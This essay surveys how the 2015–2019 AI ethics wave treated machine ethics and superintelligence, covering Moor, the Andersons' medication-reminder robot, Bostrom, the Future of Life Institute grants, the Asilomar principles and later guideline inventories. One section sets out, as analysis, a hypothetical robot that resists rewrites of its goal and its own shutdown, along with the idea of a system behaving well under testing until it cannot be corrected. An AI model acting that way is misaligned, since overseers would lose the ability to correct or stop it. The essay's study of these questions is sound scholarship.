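# How the AI ethics wave of 2015–2019 treated machine ethics and superintelligence

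## What were the two older traditions, and what was the AI ethics wave?

AI ethics is the study of how people should build and use artificial intelligence, and of how AI systems themselves should behave. For decades, a fairly small number of philosophers and computer scientists worked on it. The AI ethics wave was the surge of activity between 2015 and 2019, when governments, companies, universities and campaign groups published scores of principles for ethical AI and founded institutes, research funds and a conference.

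Two bodies of work on machines and morality were older than the wave. Researchers in machine ethics wanted to build machines that weigh moral considerations in their own decisions. Writers on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, asked how people could keep such a system from causing a catastrophe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* treats both separately from the problems that arise when people use AI as a tool, such as loss of privacy, manipulation, opacity and bias. The wave's best-known themes were among those problems.

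### Machine ethics up to 2014

Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots three laws in 1942: do not harm humans, obey them, and protect yourself, in that order of priority. Academic work stayed scattered until the 2000s. James Gips compared possible approaches in 1991 and J. Storrs Hall introduced the phrase "machine ethics" in 2000, according to the timeline in *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010), a *Scientific American* article. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, helped organise the first international symposium on the subject in 2005.

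"Ethical machine" can mean very different things, and James Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, separated four of them. Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, called the subject robot ethics. Other writers keep that label, or "roboethics", for the conduct of the people who design, sell and use robots. His four kinds are:

- An **ethical impact agent** is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. One of his examples is the robotic camel jockey, which reduced the need for enslaved boys to ride the camels in Qatar.
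- An **implicit ethical agent** has ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built into its design. A cash machine checks the balance and pays out the right amount. A cockpit alarm warns the pilot that the ground is near. Each runs a fixed reflex.
- An **explicit ethical agent** can pick out the ethically relevant facts in a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when its principles conflict.
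- A **full ethical agent** can do this too, and has consciousness, intentionality and free will as well. Normal adult humans are the standard case.

Moor wanted researchers to aim at explicit agents, because he thought full agents were too much to hope for and settling for implicit ones was "to be content with too little". He answered the objection that a machine cannot do ethics without consciousness by arguing that a chess program plays chess without it, because it gets the right information and processes it well. He took more seriously the objection that computers lacked common sense, which ethics constantly requires. He proposed starting with limited jobs, such as distributing aid after a disaster, where a robot might do well enough. He also distinguished whether a robot can make a decision well from whether it should be allowed to make it. A robot might choose a good dinner for someone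 who would still reasonably prefer to choose it herself.

An explicit agent needs a source for its ethics. Colin Allen, a philosopher of science and mind, recalled in an interview that he began by asking whether a computer could calculate the answers that Kant's or Bentham's theory gives (*Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, Austrian Ministry of Defence, 2010). That became the "top-down" approach, which *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) compares with "bottom-up" and hybrid approaches. The same distinction organises the field's main book, Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* (Oxford University Press, 2008).

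In a top-down design, engineers write rules or a whole ethical theory into the system that controls the machine. In a bottom-up design, they write no explicit moral rules. The machine tries actions and learns from rewards for the praiseworthy ones. Wendell Wallach, of Yale's bioethics centre, thought both fell short. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009), he explained that even the simple-sounding instruction to maximise net benefit requires extensive knowledge of the world, human psychology and the effects of actions. The learning algorithms of the day could not match a very young child. He expected engineers to need both approaches, along with something like emotional and social skill.

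Allen and Wallach required an artificial moral agent to have what they called functional morality, meaning that it monitors its own behaviour in light of the harm it may cause or the duties it may neglect. This needs no inner life, but it assumes that someone has good reason to let the machine make the decision. Peter Danielson questioned that assumption in his review of their book for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. He pointed out that lifts are a kind of robot train, and that nobody has to program them to choose whom to hit because the shaft keeps people off the track. He also thought the book was too pessimistic about top-down design. Pereira and Saptawijaya had already programmed a principle drawn from common human judgments about runaway-trolley dilemmas, and their program could produce reasons that people could follow.

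The working systems were small. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* describes one of each design: Marcello Guarini's neural network, trained on moral cases with known answers; MoralDM, which calculates consequences unless a "sacred value" is at stake, in which case it applies duties; and the hybrid LIDA, a broad model of human cognition. According to the article, MoralDM and LIDA model how people make decisions, which leaves open how a machine should make them.

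The Andersons went furthest towards a robot that acts on a moral principle. They chose an everyday problem in which a care robot reminds a patient to take her medicine and she refuses. The robot must then accept her refusal, remind her again, or tell a doctor. The Andersons described three duties that bear on this choice: to secure the benefit of the medicine, to prevent the harm of missing it, and to respect the autonomy of a competent adult. Each duty holds unless a stronger one overrides it, so the robot needs a rule for resolving conflicts.

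The Andersons had a program learn that rule from examples. They scored each action from −2 to +2 on each duty, which left only 18 possible cases for this type of dilemma, and gave the program the accepted answers to four. The rule it found matched the accepted answers in the other 14. The rule has the robot challenge the patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely neglect her welfare. An earlier version also required that her refusal not be fully autonomous. They then programmed the rule into Nao, a small humanoid robot. A doctor enters the time of the dose, the worst harm that missing it could cause and how long that harm would take to develop, and the most benefit the patient could lose and how long that loss would take. Nao recalculates its scores on the three duties as the hours pass, reminds the patient when the rule favours a reminder, and e-mails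 the doctor only once she stands to suffer harm or lose considerable benefit.

The match of 14 out of 14 is weaker evidence than it appears. The "accepted answers" came from the discussion in a single book on medical decisions, and the Andersons assumed that bioethicists agreed with it. With only 18 cases, a designer could have written every answer into a table. A Yale Scientific article on Wallach's work made the same point about the same situation. While a care robot's autonomy is limited, its designers can foresee a refused pill and program the response directly, so what Moor calls an implicit agent would be enough. The Andersons could say that their principle gives the robot a reason to cite when the patient asks why it reported her, and that the robot can apply it to cases nobody listed.

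### The superintelligence tradition

The second tradition began with a forecast by I. J. Good, a Cambridge-trained mathematician and former Bletchley Park codebreaker. In a paper written in 1965, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

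Good was hopeful. *Humanity's Last Invention and Our Uncertain Future*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, recounts his view that humanity's survival depended on building the machine. In a passage that the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*, Good thought it more probable than not that the machine would be built within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but later writers made his proviso about docility their main subject. In the early 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher, gave the name Friendly AI to the project of designing a system whose goals would stay good for humans as it improved itself. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, made the case for worry at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014).

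The core of that case is an argument about goals, which the care robot can illustrate. Suppose designers build a far more capable robot and score it only on doses swallowed. They want the patient to do well and keep a say in her own treatment, but doses are what they can count. In a weak robot the gap hardly matters, because the robot only nags. A stronger one finds options the designers never considered, such as crushing the pills into her soup. The designers notice and decide to rewrite the goal so that a refusal counts. Say the rewrite would cut the monthly total from 100 doses to 90. The robot scores every option by its current goal, so the rewrite registers as a loss of ten doses and being switched off as a loss of all 100. Preventing either one therefore scores higher than permitting it.

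None of this requires malice or a wish to live. Bostrom named the two general claims behind the argument. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so making a robot more intelligent would not bring its goal closer to what its designers meant. Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same intermediate steps are useful for very different final goals, such as staying in operation, keeping the current goal and gathering resources. He added that good behaviour under testing is weak evidence of safety, since a system with the wrong goal that could foresee correction would also achieve its goal better by behaving well until nobody could correct it.

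Critics can dispute the argument at several points. It applies only to a system that judges its options by one fixed goal, foresees the correction, and can stop it. No system in 2014 met all three conditions; Nao could remind, wait or send an e-mail. Designers might also build a machine that treats its own goal as provisional. Bostrom argued for working out how to do that before anyone needed it.

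The two traditions disagree about how hard it would be to repair a machine that goes wrong. Moor saw an easy answer for ethical robots: a robot that is not a full ethical agent has no rights, so people can fix it. Yudkowsky and Bostrom considered repair the hard part, because a sufficiently capable system may have reason to prevent it. The traditions did overlap, since Wallach noted that future machines might want to override restraints, and concluded that designers should build moral propensities into the foundations of complex systems instead of adding them later. But he treated this as a matter for the field's future, and expected research for the time being to stay with technologies that were available or imminent.

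### The wave

Someone from the fairness-and-privacy side would first have asked who receives the care robot's e-mail about the refusal, how long they keep it, and whether the patient agreed to a machine that logs when she takes her pills. If the estimates of harm come from studies with few people of her age or background, the robot may report some patients too readily and others too late. She should be able to find out why it reported her, and someone should answer for it if the report was a mistake. On this view the robot is a tool, and the moral decisions belong to the people who made it, bought it and set it to work.

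Documents written largely in this vocabulary arrived quickly. A short chronology:

- **Up to 2016.** A slow start, with few published principles. The White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* came out in 2016.
- **2017.** The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, issued the Asilomar AI Principles. The AI Now Institute in New York, which studies the social effects of AI, published its second yearly report.
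- **2018.** Google and the software company SAP released principles of their own. The European Commission's standing ethics advisers issued a statement on AI and robotics, and the first conference on AI, Ethics, and Society met.
- **2019.** The Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, and the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, brought out the first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*.

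The best measure of the pace comes from Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), three researchers at ETH Zurich who collected 84 documents containing principles or guidelines for ethical AI. About 74 of these (88%) had appeared after 2016, in less than three years. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34, while no African or South American country had issued one independently. Transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73. The researchers included parliamentary reports, discussion papers and company web pages, so the total measures how much organisations were publishing about AI ethics more than how many codes of conduct anyone had adopted. They also noted the suspicion that some companies published principles to avoid regulation.

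A count of documents cannot settle how far the wave took up machine ethics or the worry about superintelligence. Three tests can, if one applies them separately to each tradition:

1. **Mention.** Did the documents raise the concern at all, under its own name or in substance?
2. **Mandate.** Did an institute's charter, a funder's call or a committee's terms of reference make it part of anyone's job?
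3. **Work.** Did people then do research on it, write standards for it or build something?

The answers can differ for the same concern. Drafters of a guideline can add a sentence about future superintelligence with almost no effort, and an institute can keep a concern in its charter for years without hiring anyone to pursue it. People can also work on a concern before guidelines are written. The Andersons had a robot weighing duties in 2010, well before most of the 84 documents existed.

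## How did superintelligence concerns reach AI ethics between 2015 and 2017?

The worry about superintelligence reached mainstream AI researchers largely through a small organisation, the Future of Life Institute. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and three others founded it in 2014. Over the next three years the institute held two conferences, collected thousands of signatures for an open letter, gave out several million dollars and drew up a list of principles. The word "superintelligence" does not appear in the 2015 letter, but it does appear in the final group of the 2017 principles.

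### Puerto Rico and the open letter

The first conference took place in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Its organising committee included the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, research directors from Google and Microsoft, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook. The organisers kept the press out, and nobody could repeat another person's remarks without permission, so most of the public evidence is the programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015).

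One three-hour session was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", after Good's forecast. The organisers asked whether anyone could contain a superintelligent system, whether friendly AI was possible, and what people could do now to make a good outcome more likely. Bostrom and Tallinn spoke, as did Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX. Yudkowsky and Vinge sat on the panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind.

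Machine ethics had a smaller place on the programme. Moor and Wallach are both in the group photograph but not among the listed speakers. The session on law and ethics was mainly about liability. The organisers remarked that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 yearly road deaths in the United States, their makers would face 16,000 lawsuits and get no thanks. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist who studies moral judgment, did speak in that session.

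The letter came out within a week of the meeting. Over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). They asked for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", by which they meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An attached paper listed research priorities. The letter itself contains nothing about extinction or machines more intelligent than people. The closest it comes is a passing reference to an earlier panel on "long-term AI futures".

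Nearly 7,000 people had signed the open letter by the time *AI Magazine* printed it that winter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The earliest signatories include Russell, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main learned society. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Moor and Wallach are also among them.

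A signature on the letter is weak evidence of what the signer feared, since someone who only wanted autopilots to fail less often could sign it as readily as Bostrom could. Other people still read the letter as a statement about superintelligence. A contributor to LessWrong, a forum where Yudkowsky's ideas had a following, wrote in *Slides online from The Future of AI* that concerns about AI risk were "going mainstream". When Musk gave the institute $10 million a few days later, he cited "all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". The Christian Science Monitor's headline, *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015), went much further than anything the signatories had written.

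### What the 2015 grants paid for

Musk's gift paid for an open competition. Most of the money was for technical research on AI, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (2015), and the rest was for fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. Nearly 300 teams applied. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute chose 37 of them to share about $7 million over up to three years, as it announced in *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The US grant-maker Open Philanthropy had also contributed $1,186,000. The institute's later record, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, lists the first round at $6.5 million.

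Going by the project summaries, about ten of the 37 awards were for work on human-level or superhuman AI. Bostrom received $1.5 million, roughly a fifth of the total, for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on the policy questions that very capable AI would raise. Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, proposed to build toy models of an AI system with no incentive to resist its programmers when they correct its goals. This turned the repair problem from Bostrom's argument into a mathematical research project. Seth Baum planned to map the steps by which people might build superintelligence and estimate the probability of each. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, wanted to use computational complexity theory to predict whether superhuman thinking was feasible.

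Six awards went to machine ethics or closely related work. Vincent Conitzer's project addressed machine ethics most directly. He and his team observed that most AI systems choose by consequences alone, whereas people also weigh rights, family roles, past promises and motives. They planned to identify these factors by reviewing moral philosophy, surveying people and applying machine learning to human judgments. They would then use game theory and social choice theory, the mathematics of combining many people's preferences, to decide how much each factor should count when two conflict. They aimed to build a system that makes plausible moral judgments in realistic situations.

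Conitzer's team had a more ambitious plan than the Andersons, whose duties and accepted answers both came from medical ethics. The team would gather evidence about how people in general judge. Surveys also record people's mistakes, and the team admitted that human moral judgment has serious flaws. They hoped that people would compare their own verdicts with the system's and notice their partiality. It is not obvious how a system that learned from people's judgments would expose the partiality in them, except by weighing the same factors the same way every time.

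Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist at Padua who had helped organise the Puerto Rico meeting, worked on decisions that people and machines make together, such as those in health care. Her design was closer to the top-down tradition. Engineers would write basic ethical "laws" as constraints on what the machine may do, add further constraints whose priority depends on the context, and supply a procedure for resolving conflicts. Since a machine can rarely predict an action's exact consequences, they would also limit the probability of breaking a law. The team also planned to have machines learn some principles from data.

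The other awards in this group were more varied:

- Daniel Weld, of the University of Washington, pointed out that planning software searches through sequences of actions with no notion of harm. He proposed a way to specify social norms that a machine would never knowingly violate.
- Kaj Sotala asked whether deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI, could acquire moral concepts in the way that people do.
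- Adrian Weller, a Cambridge researcher, wanted to study AI agents that police other AI agents, report bad behaviour and possibly set traps for them.
- Wallach received $180,000 for three workshops at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. He wanted to bring together people who were working separately, and often without knowing of one another, on machines that take morally significant actions.

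One of the institute's awards, listed under Michael Wooldridge, head of computer science at Oxford, was for a code of ethics. He would work with two colleagues from philosophy and applied ethics. They planned to learn from medicine, where researchers routinely consider ethical issues when they plan a study, and to concentrate on medical AI, autonomous vehicles and automated trading. The code was for AI researchers, not for machines that make moral decisions, but the Oxford team also planned to ask whether a code could anticipate the risks of future research into superintelligence.

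One funder therefore paid for both traditions, and for work on the ethics of AI researchers, under a single heading that came from the safety side. Conitzer's team proposed moral judgment as a way to make "highly-advanced AI systems" more robust and beneficial, a phrase close to the letter's. Rossi argued that people would trust machines that behave as ethically as other humans do. Applicants tend to describe their work in the terms of the call, so this wording does not prove that either of them had adopted Bostrom's concerns.

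Open Philanthropy had a related doubt when it reviewed the grants a year and a half into the projects. Its staff had become more concerned about researchers proposing safety work in name only and then doing what they would have done anyway. They did not name the projects.

Several grants belong to both machine ethics and superintelligence research, or to neither. Russell proposed machines that learn what people want by watching what they do, which he described as a way to align the machines' values with those of humans. This answers a different question from machine ethics, though the two can look alike. A care robot that learned its patient's preferences would find out that she hates her medicine, but her preferences wouldn't settle whether it should tell the doctor. Russell's approach does help with the superintelligence problem, because a machine that is still learning what people want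 has less reason to defend a fixed goal, such as the number of doses she swallows.

The remaining awards, about half of the total, funded work on reliability, explanation, security, jobs, law and weapons. The recipients rarely mentioned superintelligence. Thomas Dietterich, for example, worked on systems that detect situations their designers didn't anticipate and then act cautiously or ask a person for help. Manuela Veloso, at Carnegie Mellon, studied robots that explain their decisions to the people around them.

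Open Philanthropy also reported signs of influence beyond the grants. Grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or attended 87 workshops. An official at the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major US government funder of basic research, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter. Russell then argued for including language like the institute's in one of the NSF's calls for proposals. This is stronger evidence that the concern was spreading than the signatures are, although the language that spread was about robustness.

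### How the Asilomar principles came about

In January 2017 the institute held its second conference, at Asilomar in California. This time the organisers wanted a statement of any views the AI community shared.

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the conference's principles were written. Before the conference, the organisers collected a long list of opinions from existing reports, looked for overlaps and condensed the list into draft principles. They then surveyed the people who were coming and revised the draft heavily. At the conference, small groups argued over each principle, wrote some new ones and sometimes produced several rival versions of the same one. Finally, the organisers asked all the participants how far they supported each version and kept only the 23 that at least 90% supported. Gizmodo reported that the discussions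 were often contentious.

A threshold that high favours wording that few people object to. It also measures agreement only among the people the organisers had invited. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, told Gizmodo that the hope was to involve a very diverse set of people while grounding the process in the expertise of those who build AI.

The text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), has three parts. Principles 1 to 5 are about research, including which questions deserve funding and how rival teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Principles 6 to 18, under the heading "Ethics and Values", include safety, transparency, privacy, shared prosperity and an arms race in autonomous weapons. The last five are the "Longer-term Issues". In paraphrase:

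19. There is no consensus on how capable AI could become, so people should avoid strong assumptions about an upper limit.
20. Advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth, and deserves planning and resources to match.
21. People must plan for the risks of AI, especially catastrophic or existential ones, and reduce them with an effort in proportion to their expected impact.
22. AI that can improve or copy itself, in a way that could rapidly increase its quality or quantity, needs strict safety and control measures.
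23. Developers should build superintelligence only to serve ethical ideals that people widely share, and everyone should benefit from it, not a single country or organisation.

These five summarise most of the older tradition's argument. Number 22 restates Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, including his proviso about control. Number 19 is a little odd because it records a lack of consensus, which both optimists and sceptics about AI could accept.

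### Who is responsible under the principles

Machine ethicists would look first at four principles in the middle group. Principle 10, "Value Alignment", says designers should build highly autonomous systems so that their goals and behaviour reliably match human values throughout their operation. Principle 11 says AI should be compatible with human dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity. Both set requirements for the machine, but neither makes it answerable for anything or requires it to reason about ethics. Moor's cash machine, which has its good behaviour built in, fits these principles more closely than a robot that weighs duties. An explicit ethical agent would also satisfy them if someone could show it was reliable.

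Under Principle 9, designers and builders of advanced AI have a stake in the moral implications of its "use, misuse, and actions", and a responsibility to shape them. The word "actions" extends that responsibility to what the machine does by itself. Under Principle 16, humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", a question Danielson had accused machine ethicists of skipping.

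The longer-term principles also make people responsible, though mostly without saying which people. Number 21 does not specify whether companies, governments or researchers must do the planning it requires. The drafters left room for a different view of the machine only in number 2, on research funding, where they included what "legal and ethical status" AI should have among the questions they wanted funders to support.

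Superintelligence gained more than machine ethics did at Asilomar. It got its own section, and value alignment, which Fallenstein and Russell had been working on with the institute's funding, went into the general ethics section. No principle called for machines able to make moral decisions, although Rossi was among the signers. But the separate section also made the long-term worries easier to set aside, because anyone who thought them far-fetched could adopt the thirteen principles on ethics and values and leave out the last five.

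### What supporters and critics said

Rossi called value alignment the principle "closest to my heart" but thought it too narrow. She wanted it to cover systems in which a person makes the final decision, since that person also needs to know that the machine works with compatible values. Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley, supported the principle for a reason close to Bostrom's. She thought robots would optimise whatever people told them to, rather than revolt, so people should describe the world they actually want.

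The longer-term principles drew more disagreement, even among people who had signed. Weld agreed with principle 19 as a scientist, but he thought it implied that superhuman general intelligence was an immediate danger, and he feared this would distract from nearer problems such as job loss. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued instead that people working on AI safety should assume AI will become as capable as possible, just as cryptographers design for the worst case. If they were wrong, he reasoned, they would only have over-prepared.

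In *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, Conn (2017) asked six researchers and philosophers about Asilomar Principle 21. Selman found it very reasonable because he was certain the risk was above zero. Weld endorsed it uneasily, arguing that the immediate danger depends less on a system's intelligence than on what it has the power to do. A trading program at Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes, while AlphaGo, DeepMind's far more intelligent Go player, could not hurt anyone.

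Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, objected to the drafters' use of "commensurate" to describe how much effort each risk deserves. If the word means proportional to expected harm, a vast harm can dominate the calculation however unlikely it is. Lin imagined a catastrophe with a probability of 0.000001 per cent. If it would kill all 7.5 billion people then alive, the expected toll is 75 deaths, the same as an even chance of an accident that kills 150. Counting future generations makes the expected toll far larger. Supporters could reply that they thought the real probability was much higher, but the principle contains no estimate.

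Nate Soares, who directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was dissatisfied with the principle from the opposite side of the debate. He thought attention should go where it would do the most good, even if that meant passing over a larger risk that nobody could do much about. He also found the principle too vague, and would have preferred it to say that machines able to learn and plan at or above human level pose enormous risks of accident worldwide "if mishandled", and that developers therefore need to trust one another enough not to rush.

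The institute published all of these comments itself, so they show the range of opinion among people who were willing to take part. Weld thought the principles implied too much about superintelligence, and Soares thought they contained too little about it. Principles revised to suit either of them would probably not have won the support of 90% of attendees.

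## How did inventories of guidelines count the two traditions?

By 2018 organisations had published enough AI guidelines for researchers to start making inventories, which are studies that record how many guidelines cover each topic. In the best-known inventory, by Jobin and colleagues, transparency is the most common topic. Privacy, fairness and accountability also rank near the top of most other inventories. Superintelligence ranks near the bottom or has no entry, and machine ethics appears even less often.

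An inventory can measure only mention, not mandate or work. A count of zero may mean that no drafter raised the topic, or that the researchers had nowhere to record it. To tell which, one has to look at how they chose and analyzed their documents.

### How the researchers counted

The quickest method is a keyword search. Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018), at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, collected 27 sets of principles for *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, 13 from universities and non-profit or professional bodies, four from governments and ten from companies. They usually took only the titles of the principles, adding explanatory text where a title made no sense alone. They then chose ten topics and wrote a short list of keywords for each.

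To catch other wordings, they used word2vec, a technique that represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words people use in similar contexts get similar numbers. They ranked candidate words by similarity to each keyword and cut the ranking off at the first word with an obviously different meaning. This added "unfair" to the list for "fairness". They counted a document as covering a topic if it contained any word on that topic's list even once.

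Jobin and colleagues instead read their 84 documents and coded them, which means assigning passages to topics so that they can be counted. One researcher tagged every relevant passage without a fixed list of tags, producing 3,457 tags, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then sorted the tags into categories taken from the literature of moral philosophy, and merged thirteen categories into eleven. Transparency appeared in the most documents, followed by justice and fairness (68 documents), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60), privacy (47), beneficence (41), freedom and autonomy (34), trust (28), sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6).

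In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2020) checked which of 22 issues were covered in 22 guidelines that he considered major. He counted an issue as covered only if the document had at least one paragraph on it, though he accepted passing mentions in documents so short that they contained nothing else. Privacy and fairness were covered most often, in 18 documents each, followed by accountability in 17.

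*AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (2021), by Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology and the Illinois Institute of Technology, covers 112 documents from 25 countries, chosen from 224 candidates and all dating from between January 2016 and July 2019. The team scored each document on 25 topics. A topic got 0 if it was absent, 1 if it was mentioned in passing, and 2 if it had its own section or principle, or if the document explained at least two of what it was, why it mattered and what to do about it. A single sentence could earn a 2 in a one-page code. Two people scored every document separately, then spent more than 40 hours settling their disagreements.

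*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024) has the largest sample, and identifies at least 17 recurring principles in 200 documents from 37 countries. It also summarises a smaller inventory by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues (2020), who sorted 36 prominent documents into eight themes. Fairness appeared in all 36 documents, privacy and accountability each in 97%, and human control of technology in 69%.

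All of these researchers looked for privacy, so their figures for it show roughly how much the method can affect the result. Jobin's team found it in 56% of their documents, Hagendorff in 82% and Fjeld's team in 97%. Jobin's team had included many brief company statements, while the other two had picked prominent documents, and Hagendorff had also wanted ones that covered the field as a whole. Each figure can be accurate for its own set of documents, but if the share for an easily recognised topic can vary by 41 percentage points, a low figure for a rarer and vaguer one should be interpreted cautiously.

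### Superintelligence in the counts

Zeng and colleagues included AGI and artificial superintelligence as a separate topic, the tenth in their table. AGI is AI able to do most intellectual tasks that a human can. The topic's keywords were "AGI", "superintelligence" and "super intelligence". Most of the 27 documents did not cover it. SAP, for example, had written extensively about collaboration, fairness, privacy and safety, and ranked tenth by keywords. It ranked joint fourteenth by number of topics, and AGI was one of the three topics it seemed to have missed.

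They saw this as a weakness. They recommended, among other things, "long-term strategic design" for AGI and superintelligence, so that people could prepare for the risks in advance.

Searching for three keywords is a crude test. Of the five longer-term Asilomar principles, only the last, on the common good, uses any of them. Without it, the researchers would have had to rely on their expanded word list to notice the Asilomar document, even though it has one principle on existential risk and another on AI that improves itself. The test is also too broad, because a document that dismissed superintelligence as a fantasy would have counted as covering the topic just as fully as one that warned about it.

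The researchers pointed out that the same word can mean different things. "Race" can refer to an arms race or to a person's race. The Asilomar drafters wanted strict control of self-improvement in machines, while the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence used the term for something it asked of its members.

Jobin and colleagues have no category for AGI, superintelligence or existential risk. The supplement to their article lists every theme they used. The risks include malfunction, misuse, deception, discrimination, surveillance, manipulation and an arms race, but not extinction or loss of control. They knew of the older debate, since their introduction cites a chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky on the ethics of AI.

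Their notes give some idea of how Jobin's team treated documents that did raise the subject. OpenAI's 2018 charter is about developing AGI for the benefit of everyone. Jobin's team cite it on benefiting humanity, avoiding concentrations of power and conflicts of interest, but a reader could not tell from these references that the charter is about AGI. They cite the Asilomar principles on privacy, cyberwarfare and shared prosperity, among other things. When they mention "aligning AI with human values" as a way of doing good, they cite principles from Dubai and a draft by the IEEE, but not Asilomar, even though one of the Asilomar principles is called "Value Alignment".

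A coder can reasonably put extinction under non-maleficence, since it is a kind of harm. But a sentence about the end of humanity then counts as much as one about a data breach, and the category's total of 60 documents does not show the difference. Reading without a fixed list should have let unexpected topics come through, but the coders then sorted what they found into categories from moral philosophy, which classifies harms more by what is wrong with them than by how large or distant they are.

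Hagendorff noticed that the subject was missing, and he changed his mind about how much it mattered. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019), a preprint, compared 15 guidelines on 18 issues. He wrote that "the most striking aspect" of what they omitted was the danger of a malevolent AGI or existential threats. He said that none of the guidelines discussed these dangers, though Bostrom and others had done so thoroughly elsewhere.

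The published version covered 22 guidelines, and in it Hagendorff took a different view of the omission. He thought some topics were missing without good reason, such as the political abuse of AI and its hidden social and ecological costs. He thought other omissions could be justified, such as those of AGI and machine consciousness, "since those technologies are purely speculative". But he added that significant parts of the AI community considered AGI and its dangers likely, so one could argue that guidelines should discuss them, under the heading of research that people might want to prohibit.

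Some of the change is in tone, since he also removed the word "astonishing" from his remarks on two other omissions, political abuse and the trolley problem. But he now judged the omission of AGI justifiable, which he did not say of the other two. In both versions he suggested that the drafters' background in computer science might explain why AGI was missing.

His finding does not fit his sample. The Asilomar principles are in both versions, and number 21 is about catastrophic and existential risks. The OpenAI charter is among the seven documents he added for publication. His rule against counting passing mentions does not explain the mismatch, because he made an exception for very short documents, and by his count the Asilomar text has 646 words and the charter 441. The preprint refers to *malevolent* AGI, which is narrower than Bostrom's worry, since that requires no malice. This distinction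 does not resolve the mismatch either, because he named existential threats in the same sentence, and in the published version he wrote simply that the guidelines do not discuss AGI.

Hagendorff credited OpenAI's charter with only four of his 22 issues, the lowest score in his table. The charter therefore appears to cover less than any other document he compared, but his list left out its main subject.

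Corrêa and colleagues later listed the lack of discussion of AGI safety and existential risk among the points in Hagendorff's work that had motivated their own.

The most informative count comes from Schiff and colleagues, whose topics included "AGI and existential threats". It was among the six topics that received the least attention, along with cultural sensitivity, psychological impacts, misinformation, human–human interaction and human–robot relationships. Most drafters who discussed it argued that the threat was uncertain or unrealistic and should not be a current priority.

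A score of 2 means that the drafters developed the topic, whichever side they took. A government that spent a page arguing against worrying about superintelligence would score as high as the Future of Life Institute. Even the low average for the topic therefore overstates how much support the concern had.

Lack of space probably doesn't explain AGI's low score in most cases, because the average document covered 15.2 of the 25 topics. Documents from governments and international bodies averaged 16.6, those from campaign groups, universities and professional bodies 15.5, and those from companies 12. The low score also isn't proof that drafters considered AGI far-fetched, because misinformation, which was clearly a real problem by 2019, scored low too.

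### Machine ethics in the counts

Zeng's team used ten topics, Jobin's team eleven principles and Hagendorff 22 issues, and none of these is about machine ethics. It appears in these studies only in comments, side columns and categories that researchers had made for other subjects.

Zeng and colleagues mentioned the question of what kind of agent a machine could be when they listed views peculiar to one organisation. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence had written that AI must follow the organisation's guidelines, just as its members must, before it could become a member of society or something close to one. The IEEE's drafters held that for the foreseeable future machines should have no rights equal to human rights, and IBM's thought that its systems would not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency. Three of the 27 documents thus contained a position on the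 question, and the researchers quoted all three but counted none. They were sympathetic to the question, since they wanted future drafters to consider both humans and future AI "as cognitive living systems".

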